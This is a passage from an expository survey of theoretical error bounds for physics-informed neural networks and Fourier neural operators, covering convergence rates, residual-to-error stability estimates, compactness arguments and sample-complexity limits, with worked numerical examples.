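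The ridge might cancel most of the existing residual's slowly varying part and leave the jagged part behind. To rule this out, the proof uses three possible ridge heights, δ, 2δ and 3δ. Any two differ by at least δ, so at most one can nearly cancel the residual inside the region, and at most one can do so on the boundary. At least one height therefore avoids this cancellation in both places. The added error is of order h_θ^(m−1) if the solution has m square-integrable derivatives, which is small enough to preserve the approximation rate.

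The resulting theorem gives a convergence rate. For a solution with m ≥ 4 such derivatives, the best admissible network has an error in ‖·‖₂ of order

h_θ^(m − 4 − d/2 + γ),

provided that this exponent is positive. The number γ, between 0 and 2, sets the weight of the boundary terms. With γ = 0 the loss is the standard one, which weights all points equally. With γ = 2 and the same spacing h inside and on the boundary, the boundary terms carry a weight of h⁻⁴. For m = 6 in two dimensions, the error falls as h_θ in the first case and as h_θ³ in the second, so a hundred times as many parameters reduce the error bound by a factor of 10 or 1,000. The approximation theorem they start from supplies networks with an error of order h_θ⁴, so the proof loses some accuracy even with the better weight.

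This rate has no known constant, so it meets only the weaker of the two requirements for a priori bounds. It also applies to the network with the smallest loss among the admissible ones, and ordinary PINN training does not enforce admissibility. For ordinary training, Ling and colleagues prove the same rate only under the assumption that the scaled ratios h_θ‖r‖₂/‖r‖₁ of the trained networks, inside the region and on the boundary, remain bounded as the networks grow. A user can estimate these ratios for a few trained networks, but the estimates do not show whether the ratios stay bounded for larger ones.

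#### The experiments

Ling and colleagues tested both versions on Poisson's equation in a square with the solution sin(πx) sin(πy). They enforced the constraint only approximately, by adding a penalty for violating it. With a threshold of 0.5, the constrained networks generally had larger errors than unconstrained ones of the same size, although the constrained networks' L² error fell faster as they grew. Raising the threshold generally reduced the error, and at a threshold of 2 the two versions gave nearly the same results. Both versions were most accurate with γ = 1, although the theorem gives the best rate for γ = 2.

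The scaled ratios of the unconstrained networks generally decreased as the networks grew, as the conditional theorem would require. For solutions with a singularity at a corner, these ratios did not grow rapidly, but the constrained networks finished training above the threshold of 1, so the penalty had not enforced the constraint. The trends were similar for −Δu + 10u³ = f, an equation the theory does not cover, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives.

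These results are mildly encouraging for ordinary PINNs, which seem to have the property the proof needs, at least on easy problems. But in the same results, the version with the stronger guarantee is usually less accurate, so users have little reason to choose it.

### Whether training finds the best network

These rates are for a network with the smallest possible loss. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also presents a PINN convergence theorem that assumes access to the minimizer, which makes the optimization error zero. The width in that theorem grows as ε^(−d), so in three dimensions a tenfold reduction in ε requires a network a thousand times as wide.

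In practice, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead. Sirignano, Spiliopoulos and Cohen (2026), in *Global Convergence of DGM and PINN Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear PDEs*, prove that this does not happen in the limit of infinite width and training time. (DGM, the Deep Galerkin Method, is a close relative of PINNs that draws new sample points at every training step.) Earlier work had shown this for linear elliptic equations. The new theorem covers semilinear ones of the form

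Au + φ(u, ∇u) = g, with u = 0 on the boundary,

where A is a linear elliptic operator and φ may depend on the solution and its first derivatives.

#### What the theorem assumes

The function φ and its first two derivatives must be bounded, and the equation must have exactly one solution. The linearized equation must also have a solution for every square-integrable right-hand side, which it does if φ never decreases as u increases. The equation −Δu + arctan(u) = g on a smooth region meets these conditions for any bounded g, and so does the string problem with a bounded load. The equation with 10u³ does not, because 10u³ is unbounded.

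Sirignano and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and random initial weights. They scale its output by N^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and multiply it by a function that vanishes on the boundary, so the result satisfies the boundary condition exactly. The loss is the integral of the squared residual over the whole region, not a sum over sample points, so it penalizes the residual everywhere.

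Training follows a clipped gradient in continuous time, as if gradient descent took infinitely small steps. Clipping leaves each neuron's rescaled gradient unchanged if its size is at most N^γ, and otherwise limits it to at most 2N^γ. Here γ is a positive number less than 1 − β, unrelated to the boundary weight above. Clipping prevents any neuron from moving far, and the effect of clipping vanishes as N grows.

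#### Why training does not get stuck

The proof first lets N go to infinity with the training time fixed. Each weight then moves very little, and the network's output follows a deterministic path Q(t). The loss can only decrease along this path. It stops decreasing only if no small change in the weights would reduce it, and the main step of the proof shows that the residual R must then be zero.

Let D be the linearized operator, which for the string is Dh = −h″. If the loss has stopped decreasing, R is orthogonal to Dh for every neuron function h, meaning that the integral of R · Dh is zero. The random initial weights cover all slopes and positions, so combinations of the infinite network's neurons can approximate any function h that vanishes on the boundary and has two square-integrable derivatives. By assumption, one of these functions solves Dh = R. R is therefore orthogonal to itself,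 which is possible only if R = 0. A finite network has only N neurons, so this argument does not rule out that its loss stops decreasing while R is nonzero.

As training time goes to infinity, Q(t) converges to the true solution together with its first derivatives, and the loss goes to zero. Sirignano and colleagues then extend the result about the loss to finite networks. For every ε > 0, there are a time t and a width N₀ such that all networks at least N₀ wide have an expected loss of at most ε from time t on.

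#### No rate and no usable width

The theorem states that t and N₀ exist but gives no formula for either. Training removes some parts of the residual faster than others, at speeds that depend on the eigenvalues of an operator. Because these eigenvalues accumulate at zero, some parts may fade extremely slowly, and the proof shows convergence but gives no rate.

When the equation is linear (φ = 0), one inequality in the proof nearly gives a convergence rate. If the infinite network can represent the true solution exactly with a finite total change in its weights, the inequality bounds the loss at time T by a constant divided by T. The constant depends on the size of that change, and therefore on the unknown solution.

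The proof bounds the gap between a network with N neurons and its infinite-width limit by a product of two factors. The first includes the network's random initial output, typically of order N^(1/2−β), and a bound on the movement of its weights, of order N^(β−1+γ). Because γ is positive, at least one of these terms shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/4) for any choice of β, so reducing this factor tenfold takes more than 10,000 times as many neurons. The second factor grows exponentially with training time. Real networks may do much better than this estimate, but users can't rely on it to choose a network's width.

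Two other papers from late 2026 address training. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) covers optimizers that use curvature, again in the limit of very wide networks. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) covers finite networks and linear equations, and gives explicit conditions on the width and step size under which gradient descent reduces the sampled loss by at least a fixed percentage at every step. The guarantee requires that the matrix describing how changes in the weights affect the sampled residuals be positive definite, and the paper shows how to check this.

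That rate holds for a finite network, but it applies to the loss at the sample points, not the error of the solution. It also requires a network that is wide compared with the number of samples, and such a network can drop steeply between sample points. Sirignano and colleagues avoid this problem by using exact integrals, but they give no rate.

### Network size, sample points and training time

In the finite element method, shrinking the cells can reduce the error. *NEUFENET* (Khara, Balu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this still works when a network produces the finite-element solution. The network outputs the values at the grid points, and ordinary finite-element functions interpolate between them. The loss is the energy ½∫|∇v|² − ∫fv, whose minimizer over all finite-element functions is the usual finite-element solution. The method uses no scattered sample points and satisfies fixed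 boundary values exactly.

Khara and colleagues bound the total error by the sum of a training error, a network error and the usual finite-element error, which for the simplest elements is of order h² in the L² norm. Only the finite-element error has a known dependence on h. They also prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer network can reproduce the correct grid values exactly, but the proof does not show how to find that network.

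Their formula for the training error also relies on linearity. It equates half the squared distance, in the energy norm, between the trained network's output and the best network's output with the difference in their energies. This step uses Galerkin orthogonality, which holds for the finite-element solution but generally not for the best network's output, because the network's possible outputs do not form a linear space. The formula is correct if the finite-element solution replaces the best network's output, but it then measures the network and training errors together.

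Khara and colleagues solved Poisson's equation on a square, again with the solution sin(πx) sin(πy), on grids from h = 1/8 to h = 1/256. When they minimized the energy directly over the grid values, without a network, the error fell as h². It also fell as h² when they made the network deeper for each finer grid, reaching 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ on a 256 × 256 grid. When they kept the same network on all grids, the error rose once h was below 1/32, instead of falling by a factor of four each time h was halved. The number of unknown grid values increases from about 1,000 at h = 1/32 to about 65,000 at h = 1/256, and Khara and colleagues explain that a fixed network can no longer produce all the functions that the finer grid allows.

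Raising one setting alone is also not enough for a PINN. Widening the network without adding sample points makes it easier to fit the samples with a wrong solution. Ling and colleagues specify how to increase network size and sample points together, but their analysis does not cover training. Sirignano and colleagues include training, but their estimate requires the width to grow with the training time by an unknown amount.

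Refinement can still work in practice. In *PINNsur*, Jain, Kairanda and colleagues (2026) trained PINNs for equations on curved surfaces with widths from 30 to 150 and plotted the error against the number of weights. They trained each network for 150,000 iterations, although training usually leveled off after about 50,000. They counted a method as convergent if the error fell faster than the number of weights to the power −0.3 and the correlation between the two on a logarithmic plot was below −0.5. This test is lenient, because a method can pass even if it needs ten times as many weights to halve the error.

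Jain and colleagues' method converged under refinement on a wide range of surfaces and boundary conditions, and on a flat region it converged similarly to finite elements with a comparable number of unknowns. Two earlier neural methods did not converge under the same refinement, which Jain and colleagues attribute to activation functions that capture high frequencies less well than the sine waves in their own network. Their method still failed to converge when the solution had high frequencies or a very large range of values.

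## When a small equation residual means a small error

After training a PINN, the user knows its loss but not its error. Sirignano and colleagues prove that training drives the residual to zero in the limit of very wide networks, as does *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. That helps only if a small residual implies a small error. Mishra and Molinaro (2021) prove the standard theorem linking the two in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*. The theorem covers a wide range of equations, but some of its terms depend on the trained network, so it gives no bound before training.

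### From the loss to the error

Write the equation as D(u) = f, where D contains the derivatives and may be nonlinear. The proof starts from a stability estimate,

‖v − u‖ ≤ C_pde · ‖D(v) − D(u)‖.

Since D(u) = f, the right-hand side is C_pde times the size of the residual r. The user can't integrate r² exactly, but the PINN loss approximates the integral with N sample points. If E_T is the square root of the loss, a standard error bound for numerical integration gives

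‖r‖² ≤ E_T² + C_quad · N^(−α).

Together, the two inequalities bound the error:

‖v − u‖ ≤ C_pde · E_T + C_pde · √C_quad · N^(−α/2).

For the string with exact boundary values, C_pde is 1/π² in the L² norm. With the trapezoidal rule on 100 cells, α is 2 and C_quad is one twelfth of the largest second derivative of r². If a trained network has the residual 0.01 sin(3πx), then E_T is 0.0071, the quadrature term adds 0.0004, and the error is at most 0.00076. The actual error is about 0.00008.

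The theorem also applies to the earlier network, which has zero loss and an error of 5 sin(100πx). The derivatives of the network's squared residual are so large that the bound is about 64,000, while the actual L² error is 3.5.

The terms become known at different times:

| Term | When the user knows it |
|---|---|
| N, the number of sample points | Before training |
| α, the rate of the integration rule | Before training, if the residual is sure to be smooth enough |
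| E_T, the square root of the loss | After training |
| C_quad, from the derivatives of r² | After training, and only by bounding these derivatives over the whole region |
| C_pde for a linear equation | Before training, if somebody has worked it out |
| C_pde for a nonlinear equation | Often never, because it can depend on the unknown solution as well as on the trained network |

Mishra and Molinaro point out that the proof doesn't rely on any property of neural networks or how they are trained. The inequality holds for any sufficiently smooth function, including a half-trained network, so it can't guarantee that E_T will be small.

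In high dimensions, grids of sample points become too large, so users draw the points at random. Training fits the network to those points, so the average residual there may be lower than the average over the whole domain. Mishra and Molinaro therefore also evaluate the residual at validation points chosen independently of the training points. The average over N validation points has a statistical error of order 1/√N.

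This check would often catch the steep drop from the previous section, where the residual exceeds 1 on about 0.5% of the interval. A hundred random points would all miss that stretch about 60% of the time, but a thousand would all miss it about 0.6% of the time. Catching a steeper drop would take more points.

### Why there is still no bound in advance

An a priori version of the theorem has to bound E_T and both constants before training. De Ryck and Mishra bound E_T by assuming that training finds the global minimum, so the loss is no larger than that of the good network from the existence theorem. To bound the constants, they need a limit on the derivatives of every network that training might return, which usually means limiting the weights.

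Even then, the sampling term can require very many points. For N random points and a network with n parameters, De Ryck and Mishra bound the expected gap between the squared loss over the region and the squared loss on the samples. If the squared loss never exceeds 1, the bound is roughly the square root of 2n · ln(…)/N. With 10,000 parameters and a logarithm of 20, reducing this term to 0.01 takes four billion sample points. This is a worst-case estimate, and real networks may need far fewer.

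The whole argument works for some equations, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with periodic boundaries, for which De Ryck and Mishra present an a priori bound. They give the network size, weight limit and number of sample points for an error of order ε, but again only if training reaches the global minimum. In two dimensions, the bound requires the solution to have more than 84 square-integrable derivatives. The required number of interior points grows faster than ε^(−6) however smooth the solution is, so reducing ε tenfold takes more than a million times as many.

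A result for Poisson's equation is more favorable in high dimensions. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained with an energy loss, and requires f to belong to a class that such networks approximate well. The expected squared error, including the error in the slope, then falls as N^(−1/3) in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors. This result also assumes that training reaches a global minimum.

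#### A conservation law

The argument fails for scalar conservation laws, such as simple models of traffic density, because their solutions can develop jumps, where the ordinary residual is undefined. A weak PINN avoids this by multiplying the equation by smooth test functions and integrating, which moves the derivatives onto the test functions. Training minimizes the residual under the worst test function, the one that makes the residual largest.

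De Ryck and Mishra bound the average absolute error of a weak PINN at the final time by a constant times the sum of three terms. Two are the training error and a sampling term that shrinks as the number of points grows. The third is

(1 + S) · ln(1/ε)³ · ε,

where S measures the largest values and slopes of the trained network, and ε controls how sharp the test functions may be. If S is 100, this term is about 0.27 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.006 for ε = 10⁻⁸. After training, the user can compute S and see whether the term is small.

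S is unknown before training. A network needs steep slopes to imitate a jump, and a smaller ε requires a larger network, whose slopes may be steeper still. De Ryck and Mishra explain that most available bounds on S are overestimates that grow as ε shrinks. If such a bound grows like 1/ε, the third term grows like ln(1/ε)³ as ε goes to zero. They conclude that the result is too weak to give an a priori bound. By contrast, the simplest stable grid schemes for the same equations have a known convergence rate.

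### Equations that amplify the residual

A tiny residual can still come with a large error if C_pde is large. For a linear equation, De Ryck and Mishra identify this constant as the norm of the inverse operator, which measures how much solving the equation can amplify its right-hand side.

#### Resonance

The equation

−u″ − κ²u = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0,

describes a string that a load shakes at a steady frequency, with κ proportional to that frequency. If the residual is sin(ωx), with ω a multiple of π, the error is sin(ωx)/(ω² − κ²). For κ = 0 and ω = π, the error is about a tenth of the residual. For κ = 3 it is 1.15 times the residual, and for κ = 3.14 it is 100 times. A residual of 0.001 may then come with an error of 0.1. At κ = π, adding any multiple of sin(πx) to a solution gives another solution, so no stability estimate can hold.

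Finite elements also become less accurate near resonance, but refining the mesh restores the accuracy. For κ = 3.14 and f = sin(πx), piecewise linear elements on cells of width 0.01 give an error of about 7.5%, and halving the width reduces it to about 2%. With a PINN, the user knows that the residual must be about a thousand times smaller than at κ = 0 for the same error, but not which network or how much training will make it that small.

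#### Allen–Cahn

The Allen–Cahn equation, u_t = νu_xx + u − u³, models a material that separates into two phases, u = 1 and u = −1. With periodic boundaries, subtracting the equation for u from the one for the network v gives an equation for the error e. Multiplying it by 2e and integrating over space gives

d/dt ‖e‖² ≤ (1 + 2M)‖e‖² + ‖r‖².

M is the largest slope of the function u − u³, which is 1. The diffusion term can only reduce the error, so it drops out. The extra 1 comes from the inequality 2re ≤ r² + e². If the network starts from the exact initial state and ‖r‖ is at most ρ at all times, then

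‖e(T)‖² ≤ ρ² · (exp((1 + 2M)T) − 1)/(1 + 2M).

The factor after ρ² is about 6.4 at T = 1 and about a million at T = 5. The error itself is therefore at most about 2.5 times the residual at T = 1 and 1,000 times the residual at T = 5.

Some of this growth is real, because the state u = 0 solves the equation but is unstable. A constant residual ρ moves the network's solution away from it by about ρ(e^T − 1), or 147ρ at T = 5, as long as the error remains small. Near the stable state u = 1, the same residual causes an error of only about ρ/2, however long the run. The bound is the same in both cases because it uses the largest slope of u − u³ rather than the slope near the actual solution.

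#### Constants that depend on the solution

For the Navier–Stokes equations, the bound on the squared error contains the factor T · exp(T(2d²G + 1)), where G is the largest velocity gradient of the true flow and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions with G = 1, this factor is about 8,100 at T = 1 and 130 million at T = 2. Users rarely know G before solving the problem. For a conservation law with a little viscosity, the constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the steepest slope of the solution. That slope can grow without limit as the viscosity goes to zero, which makes the bound useless.

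The link between residual and error is weakest in some inverse problems. Suppose the user knows the source term f everywhere in Poisson's equation, but knows the solution u only in part of the region and has no boundary values. De Ryck and Mishra give an error bound proportional to |log R|^(−τ), where R is the total residual and τ is between 0 and 1. Reducing R from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the logarithm, which reduces the bound by less than half. This difficulty comes from the missing boundary data, and it affects other methods too.

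### Losses that measure the wrong quantity

A stability estimate holds only for particular norms of the residual and the boundary mismatch. If the loss uses different norms, it can be small while the error is large.

The boundary weight is a simple example. For the string, v = u + 0.1 satisfies the equation exactly but misses both boundary values by 0.1. Its loss is 0.02 with a boundary weight of 1 and 0.000002 with a weight of 0.0001, but its error is 0.1 in both cases. To bound the boundary mismatch, the user must divide the loss by the weight, so a small loss is almost meaningless when the weight is tiny.

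A loss can also omit a condition altogether. Extended PINNs (XPINNs) divide the region into parts, train a separate network on each, and penalize differences in the networks' values and residuals where the parts meet. Suppose a string with fixed ends and no load, whose true solution is zero, is divided in the middle. A tent function that rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 has zero residual on each half. Its values and residuals match in the middle, so the loss is zero, but the maximum error is 1/2. Conservative PINNs also penalize differences in flux, which here is the slope, so the jump from 1 to −1 would make their loss positive. De Ryck and Mishra report a stability estimate for conservative PINNs on several types of equation, but not for XPINNs on Poisson's equation or the heat equation.

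A small mean squared residual can also fail to guarantee a small error. De Ryck and Mishra cite a theorem for one Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a type used in optimal control, in d dimensions. If the loss averages the residual to a power p of at most d/4, the loss can be arbitrarily small while the error is arbitrarily large. The usual loss has p = 2, so this applies in eight or more dimensions. For a small loss to guarantee a small error, p must grow with d, which gives more weight to large residuals in small regions.

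A bound on the average error also does not bound the error at a given point. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) develops separate estimates for that error.

#### Boundary values in two or more dimensions

The ordinary loss measures the boundary mismatch by its mean square. On the unit square, suppose the error of a PINN for Poisson's equation is

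e(x, y) = 0.01 · sin(nπx) · sinh(nπ(1 − y))/sinh(nπ).

This function has zero residual inside the square. It is a ripple of height 0.01 on the bottom side and zero on the other three. The mean-square boundary mismatch is the same for every n, but the L² error in the slope grows from 0.125 at n = 100 to 1.25 at n = 10,000.

The same weakness appears in the estimates for the heat and Navier–Stokes equations. The loss does not control the slope of the error at the boundary, so the proofs bound that slope separately. As a result, the boundary mismatch enters the squared error only to the first power. De Ryck and Mishra note that the error then scales as the square root of E_T, and experiments on both equations roughly agree. Since E_T is the square root of the loss, reducing the error tenfold means reducing the loss about 10,000-fold.

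### Consistent PINNs

Bonito, DeVore and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence and error control of consistent PINNs for elliptic PDEs*, start from the norms that the equation requires. They study Poisson's equation on a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube, and measure the error in both u and its slopes. Up to constant factors, this error equals the sum of

- the residual in the norm H⁻¹, which is weaker than L² and gives little weight to rapid oscillations
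- the boundary mismatch in the norm H^(1/2), which is stronger than L² and penalizes rapid oscillations along the boundary

The ordinary loss uses L² for both. That is stricter than necessary inside the region and too lenient on the boundary.

Neither norm can be computed directly from values at sample points. In the interior, Bonito and colleagues replace the H⁻¹ norm with an average of the residual raised to a power γ. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, they use γ = 2d/(d + 2), or 1.2 for d = 3, which is the smallest power for which the average controls the H⁻¹ norm. On the boundary, they keep the mean-square mismatch and add a sum over all pairs of boundary points. Each pair contributes the squared difference between the mismatches at its two points, divided by the distance between the points raised to the power d. If the points are close enough together to resolve a fine ripple in the mismatch, the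 ripple makes this sum large because nearby points have very different mismatches.

They also work out the best accuracy that any method can achieve from m values of f and the boundary data. Because values at sample points do not determine f between them, they assume that f has s derivatives, in a suitable average sense, and that the boundary data come from a function on the whole region with t derivatives, all with known bounds. The best possible error then falls as m to the power

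−min(s/d, (t − 1)/(d − 1)).

With s = t = 2, the error falls as 1/m in two dimensions and as 1/√m in three. Minimizing the corrected loss nearly achieves this rate if the network class approximates the solutions well enough and training finds a near-minimizer. Bonito and colleagues do not address whether gradient descent finds one. They do show that finite elements, applied to a piecewise polynomial fit of the same data, achieve the same rate on a fine enough mesh.

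After training, the corrected loss also bounds the error of any candidate solution whose smoothness the user can bound, up to an unspecified constant and the best possible sampling error. In tests on a two-dimensional Poisson equation, the corrected losses reduced the error significantly, especially when the solution was not very smooth, which is a practical reason to use them even without a full guarantee.

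Similar norms appear in nonlinear problems. *Deep-Learning Solvers and Surrogates for Infinity and p-Laplace Problems* (2026) proves that PINNs converge for an equation in which the conductivity depends on the slope of the solution. The theorem assumes that the residual and the boundary mismatch vanish in such norms, but the paper notes that training on finitely many points does not guarantee this.

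### Networks in a compact set

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence result that needs no stability constant. The result assumes that the equation has exactly one solution and that the size of the residual depends continuously on the function. If a sequence of networks stays in a compact set and its residuals go to zero, the networks converge to the solution.

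In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. By continuity, the limit of any such subsequence has zero residual, so it is the solution. If the whole sequence did not converge to the solution, some subsequence would stay at least a fixed distance away from it. But that subsequence would itself have a subsequence converging to the solution, which is a contradiction. The argument gives no convergence rate.

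De Ryck and Mishra describe a precedent for this idea, a 2020 result by Shin for linear elliptic and parabolic equations. In that result, an extra smoothness term in the loss ensures that the networks converge when the loss vanishes, but there is no convergence rate either.

#### Whether the user can check the premise

Mukherjee and colleagues propose to enforce compactness with a penalty that applies when a bound on the network's steepest slope exceeds a fixed limit. The bound may be crude as long as it is valid. The theorem for this penalty requires the residual to change only slightly when the network's values change slightly. Differential equations violate this condition. On the string, for example, a ripple of height 0.001 changed the residual by 99.

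The tent function shows that limiting the slope is not enough for the string. Moving its corner between the sample points 0.50 and 0.51 and rounding it off there gives a smooth function whose slope is never much more than 1 and whose second derivative is zero at every sample point. A network whose error has this shape has zero sampled loss but an error of about 1/2. As with the steep drop, adding sample points does not help. To exclude such errors, the compact set must also limit how fast the second derivative varies.

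Limiting the weights would do this for a network of fixed size. *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026) suggests such a limit because PINN training may otherwise have no minimizer. Tanh networks are infinitely smooth, so they can approach a less smooth solution but never reach it. *Convergence and error analysis of PINNs* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, recommends preventing overfitting with ridge regularization, which penalizes the squares of the weights.

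Networks of one size with bounded weights form a compact set, so their residuals can approach zero only if the set already contains the exact solution. Otherwise the networks have to grow, and a single smoothness limit has to hold for all of them. Testing a finite number of trained networks can't confirm that it does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their slope bound stayed stable or decreased as the networks became wider. This is encouraging, but the hidden weights in their networks were random and fixed, and the bound covers only the slope.

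A user can bound the error of one trained network without assuming anything about other networks. For the string with exact boundary values, suppose the residual is at most 0.01 at the sample points, its slope is at most 10 everywhere, and no point is more than 0.005 from a sample. The residual is then at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.06 everywhere, and the stability estimate bounds the error by 0.06/8 = 0.0075. Mukherjee and colleagues also use verified residuals and stability estimates to compute numerical bounds. For one PINN trained on the Allen–Cahn equation, they obtained an error bound of 0.041, while the PINN differed from a conventional numerical solution by 0.022.

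## How neural operators depend on training data and on the grid

A neural operator learns from solved examples, and its error depends on the number of parameters, the number of training solutions and the number of grid points the network runs on. The user can increase all three. Each has its own theorems, several of which limit how fast the error can fall.

### The Fourier neural operator

Many of the theorems cover the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a widely used architecture that works on a rectangular region and treats the functions on it as periodic. It first converts the input at each point into a list of values, or channels. Each hidden layer then computes

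σ(Wv + Fv + b),

where v is the output of the previous layer, W is a matrix that mixes the channels at each point, b is a learned offset that may vary from point to point, and σ is the activation function. The operator F connects distant points. It splits v into waves, discards those above a cutoff frequency, multiplies the others by learned matrices and adds them up again. A final layer converts the channels into the output function.

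The string problem shows why this suits many PDEs. A load of sin(kπx) causes a sag of sin(kπx)/(kπ)², so solving it means dividing each wave in the load by (kπ)². Once the load is extended to a periodic function, F can do this exactly for every wave up to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 12 and no other terms, the network returns zero for the load sin(13πx), an error of up to 0.0006. Removing that error requires a higher cutoff, which adds many parameters. In two dimensions, a layer with 64 channels and a cutoff of 12 has up to 64² × 25², or 2.56 million, learned multipliers.

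### How large the network must be

Universal approximation theorems, which show that some neural operator can reach any desired accuracy, also hold for FNOs. *Operator Learning* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Stuart, 2024) explains that these theorems set no limit on the size of the network or the amount of data, and do not account for training.

Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, ask how large the network must be if all we know about the operator is that it is smooth, meaning that its output is r times differentiable with respect to the input function. They consider sets of inputs that include all functions of the form

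u = A · Σ j^(−α) yⱼ eⱼ, with every yⱼ between 0 and 1,

where the eⱼ are, for example, waves of increasing frequency. The coefficients yⱼ can vary independently, so the inputs have infinitely many dimensions, although the later ones matter less. Lanthaler and Stuart prove that there is a smooth map from these inputs to single numbers that is very hard to approximate. Once ε is small enough, every network with a worst-case error of at most ε has at least

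exp(c · ε^(−1/((α + 1 + δ)r)))

parameters, where c is a positive constant and δ can be as small as one likes. They call this the curse of parametric complexity. The theorem covers networks with the activation max(0, x), known as ReLU, that read the input through finitely many linear measurements. DeepONet, another common neural operator, is of this kind.

With r = 1, α = 2 and δ close to zero, the power of ε is about −1/3. If the bound requires 100 parameters at some accuracy, reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the exponent by ten and raises the requirement to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ parameters. With r = 2, the same reduction raises it to about two million.

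The proof starts from functions of D variables with r derivatives. Approximating the hardest of these to error ε takes at least ε^(−γD/r) parameters, where γ is a fixed constant. An infinite-dimensional input contains a D-dimensional problem for every D, so raising D makes the operator harder to approximate. But the later coefficients affect the input less, which makes the problem easier again. Lanthaler and Stuart combine hard functions for all D in a single map and find the D that gives the largest bound. This D grows as a power of 1/ε, and the required number of parameters grows exponentially with D.

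The theorem does not cover an FNO with exact integrals, because an integral of σ(u(x)) cannot be computed from finitely many linear measurements of u. In practice, the FNO runs on a grid with N points in each of d directions, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network with at most about N^(2d) times as many parameters. By the theorem, that network must be exponentially large, so either the FNO or the grid must be too.

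General upper bounds are also discouraging. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) cites one for an early architecture by Chen and Chen. The size required to reach error ε grows like ε^(−ε^(−C)), where C depends on the dimension of the input's domain. If C were 1, this would be 10¹⁰ for ε = 0.1 and 10²⁰⁰ for ε = 0.01.

Experiments show much faster convergence than the general theory suggests. One possible reason, according to *Numerical Neural Operator*, is that the PDEs in the tests have structure that the theory leaves out. Another is that the test inputs are often simple, because researchers generate them by varying a limited number of Fourier coefficients. If the inputs have ten random coefficients, the operator is being tested as a function of only ten numbers, so a good result is weak evidence of accuracy on rougher inputs.

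### Operators that need far fewer parameters

Lanthaler and Stuart's map is an artificial worst case. For several kinds of operator that arise from PDEs, the number of parameters needed grows only as a power of 1/ε. Nobody has a complete description of these operators, and Lanthaler and Stuart know of no equivalent description for finite elements or spectral methods.

One kind is holomorphic operators, whose output is a power series in the parameters of the input. For example, a string with stiffness 1 + y satisfies −(1 + y)u″ = f, and its sag is

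u = u₀ · (1 − y + y² − y³ + …),

where u₀ is the sag for y = 0. After n terms, the relative error is |y|ⁿ. If y is between −1/2 and 1/2, ten terms are enough for an error below 0.1%, and a small network can compute ten terms.

Another way out is for the network to imitate a classical solver. Chandramoorthy, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2026), in *From Spectral Methods to Sample Complexity Bounds for Fourier Neural Operators*, apply this idea to equations that evolve in time with some dissipation, such as diffusion or viscosity. The Allen–Cahn equation, u_t = νu_xx + u − u³, is one of them. On a periodic interval of length 2π, a simple spectral scheme advances the coefficient of the wave with frequency k by one time step as follows:

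ûₖ(new) = (ûₖ + Δt · gₖ) / (1 + νk²Δt),

where gₖ is the corresponding coefficient of u − u³. An FNO can approximate u − u³ point by point with a few ordinary layers. The division by 1 + νk²Δt is a multiplication of each wave by a fixed number, which F can do exactly. A chain of such blocks, one for each time step, approximates the whole solver. As in the argument of Lax and Richtmyer, the stability of the scheme keeps the small errors in each block from growing too much. Reducing the time-stepping error of this first-order scheme tenfold takes about ten times as many blocks, which is far from exponential growth.

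Chandramoorthy and colleagues prove that FNOs of moderate size can approximate any operator that has a suitable spectral scheme, including those for the Navier–Stokes, Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations. The theorem applies to a fixed final time. It establishes only that such a network exists, and a trained network need not resemble the solver.

Lanthaler and Stuart add a third approach for Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe moving fronts and optimal control problems. For short times, the solution spreads from the initial state along curves called characteristics. Position, solution value and slope change along each curve according to an ordinary differential equation. In d dimensions, these quantities amount to 2d + 1 numbers, so the network only has to learn a map between finite-dimensional spaces. The method then reconstructs the solution from its values at the scattered endpoints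 of the curves.

### How many training solutions are needed

Even if a small and accurate network exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) studies operators that small networks can approximate accurately. For a chosen α, the class contains every operator that ReLU networks with n nonzero parameters can approximate with a worst-case error of at most n^(−α), for every n. No parameter may be larger than 1. If α is 5, doubling the number of parameters divides this error bound by 32.

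Grohs and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee, for their whole class, an error that falls as N^(−α) in the number N of training examples, even though the error falls at that rate in the number of parameters. For polynomials the two rates match, because n examples are enough to determine n parameters. The proof measures the error by its L^p average over inputs, the pth root of the mean of the error to the power p. For p = 2 this is the root mean square, and a larger p gives more weight to the inputs with the largest errors. If a method guarantees an error of order N^(−β) for the whole class, then β is at most 1/p, however large α is. For the worst-case error over a compact set of inputs, no positive β is possible.

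| Error measure | Training solutions needed for a tenfold smaller guaranteed error, at best |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 10 times as many |
| p = 2 | 100 times as many |
| p = 4 | 10,000 times as many |
| p = 10 | 10 billion times as many |
| Worst case | More than any fixed power of N allows |

Computing this many training solutions takes a long time if each one takes 2.2 seconds, as with the conventional solver in the fluid-flow test by Kovachki, Li and colleagues. A thousand solutions take 37 minutes. For p = 2, reducing the error tenfold requires 100,000 solutions, which take 61 hours, and reducing it tenfold again requires 255 days. Reducing the L² error of the finite-element solution for the string tenfold takes only about 3.2 times as many cells.

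#### A bump between the training inputs

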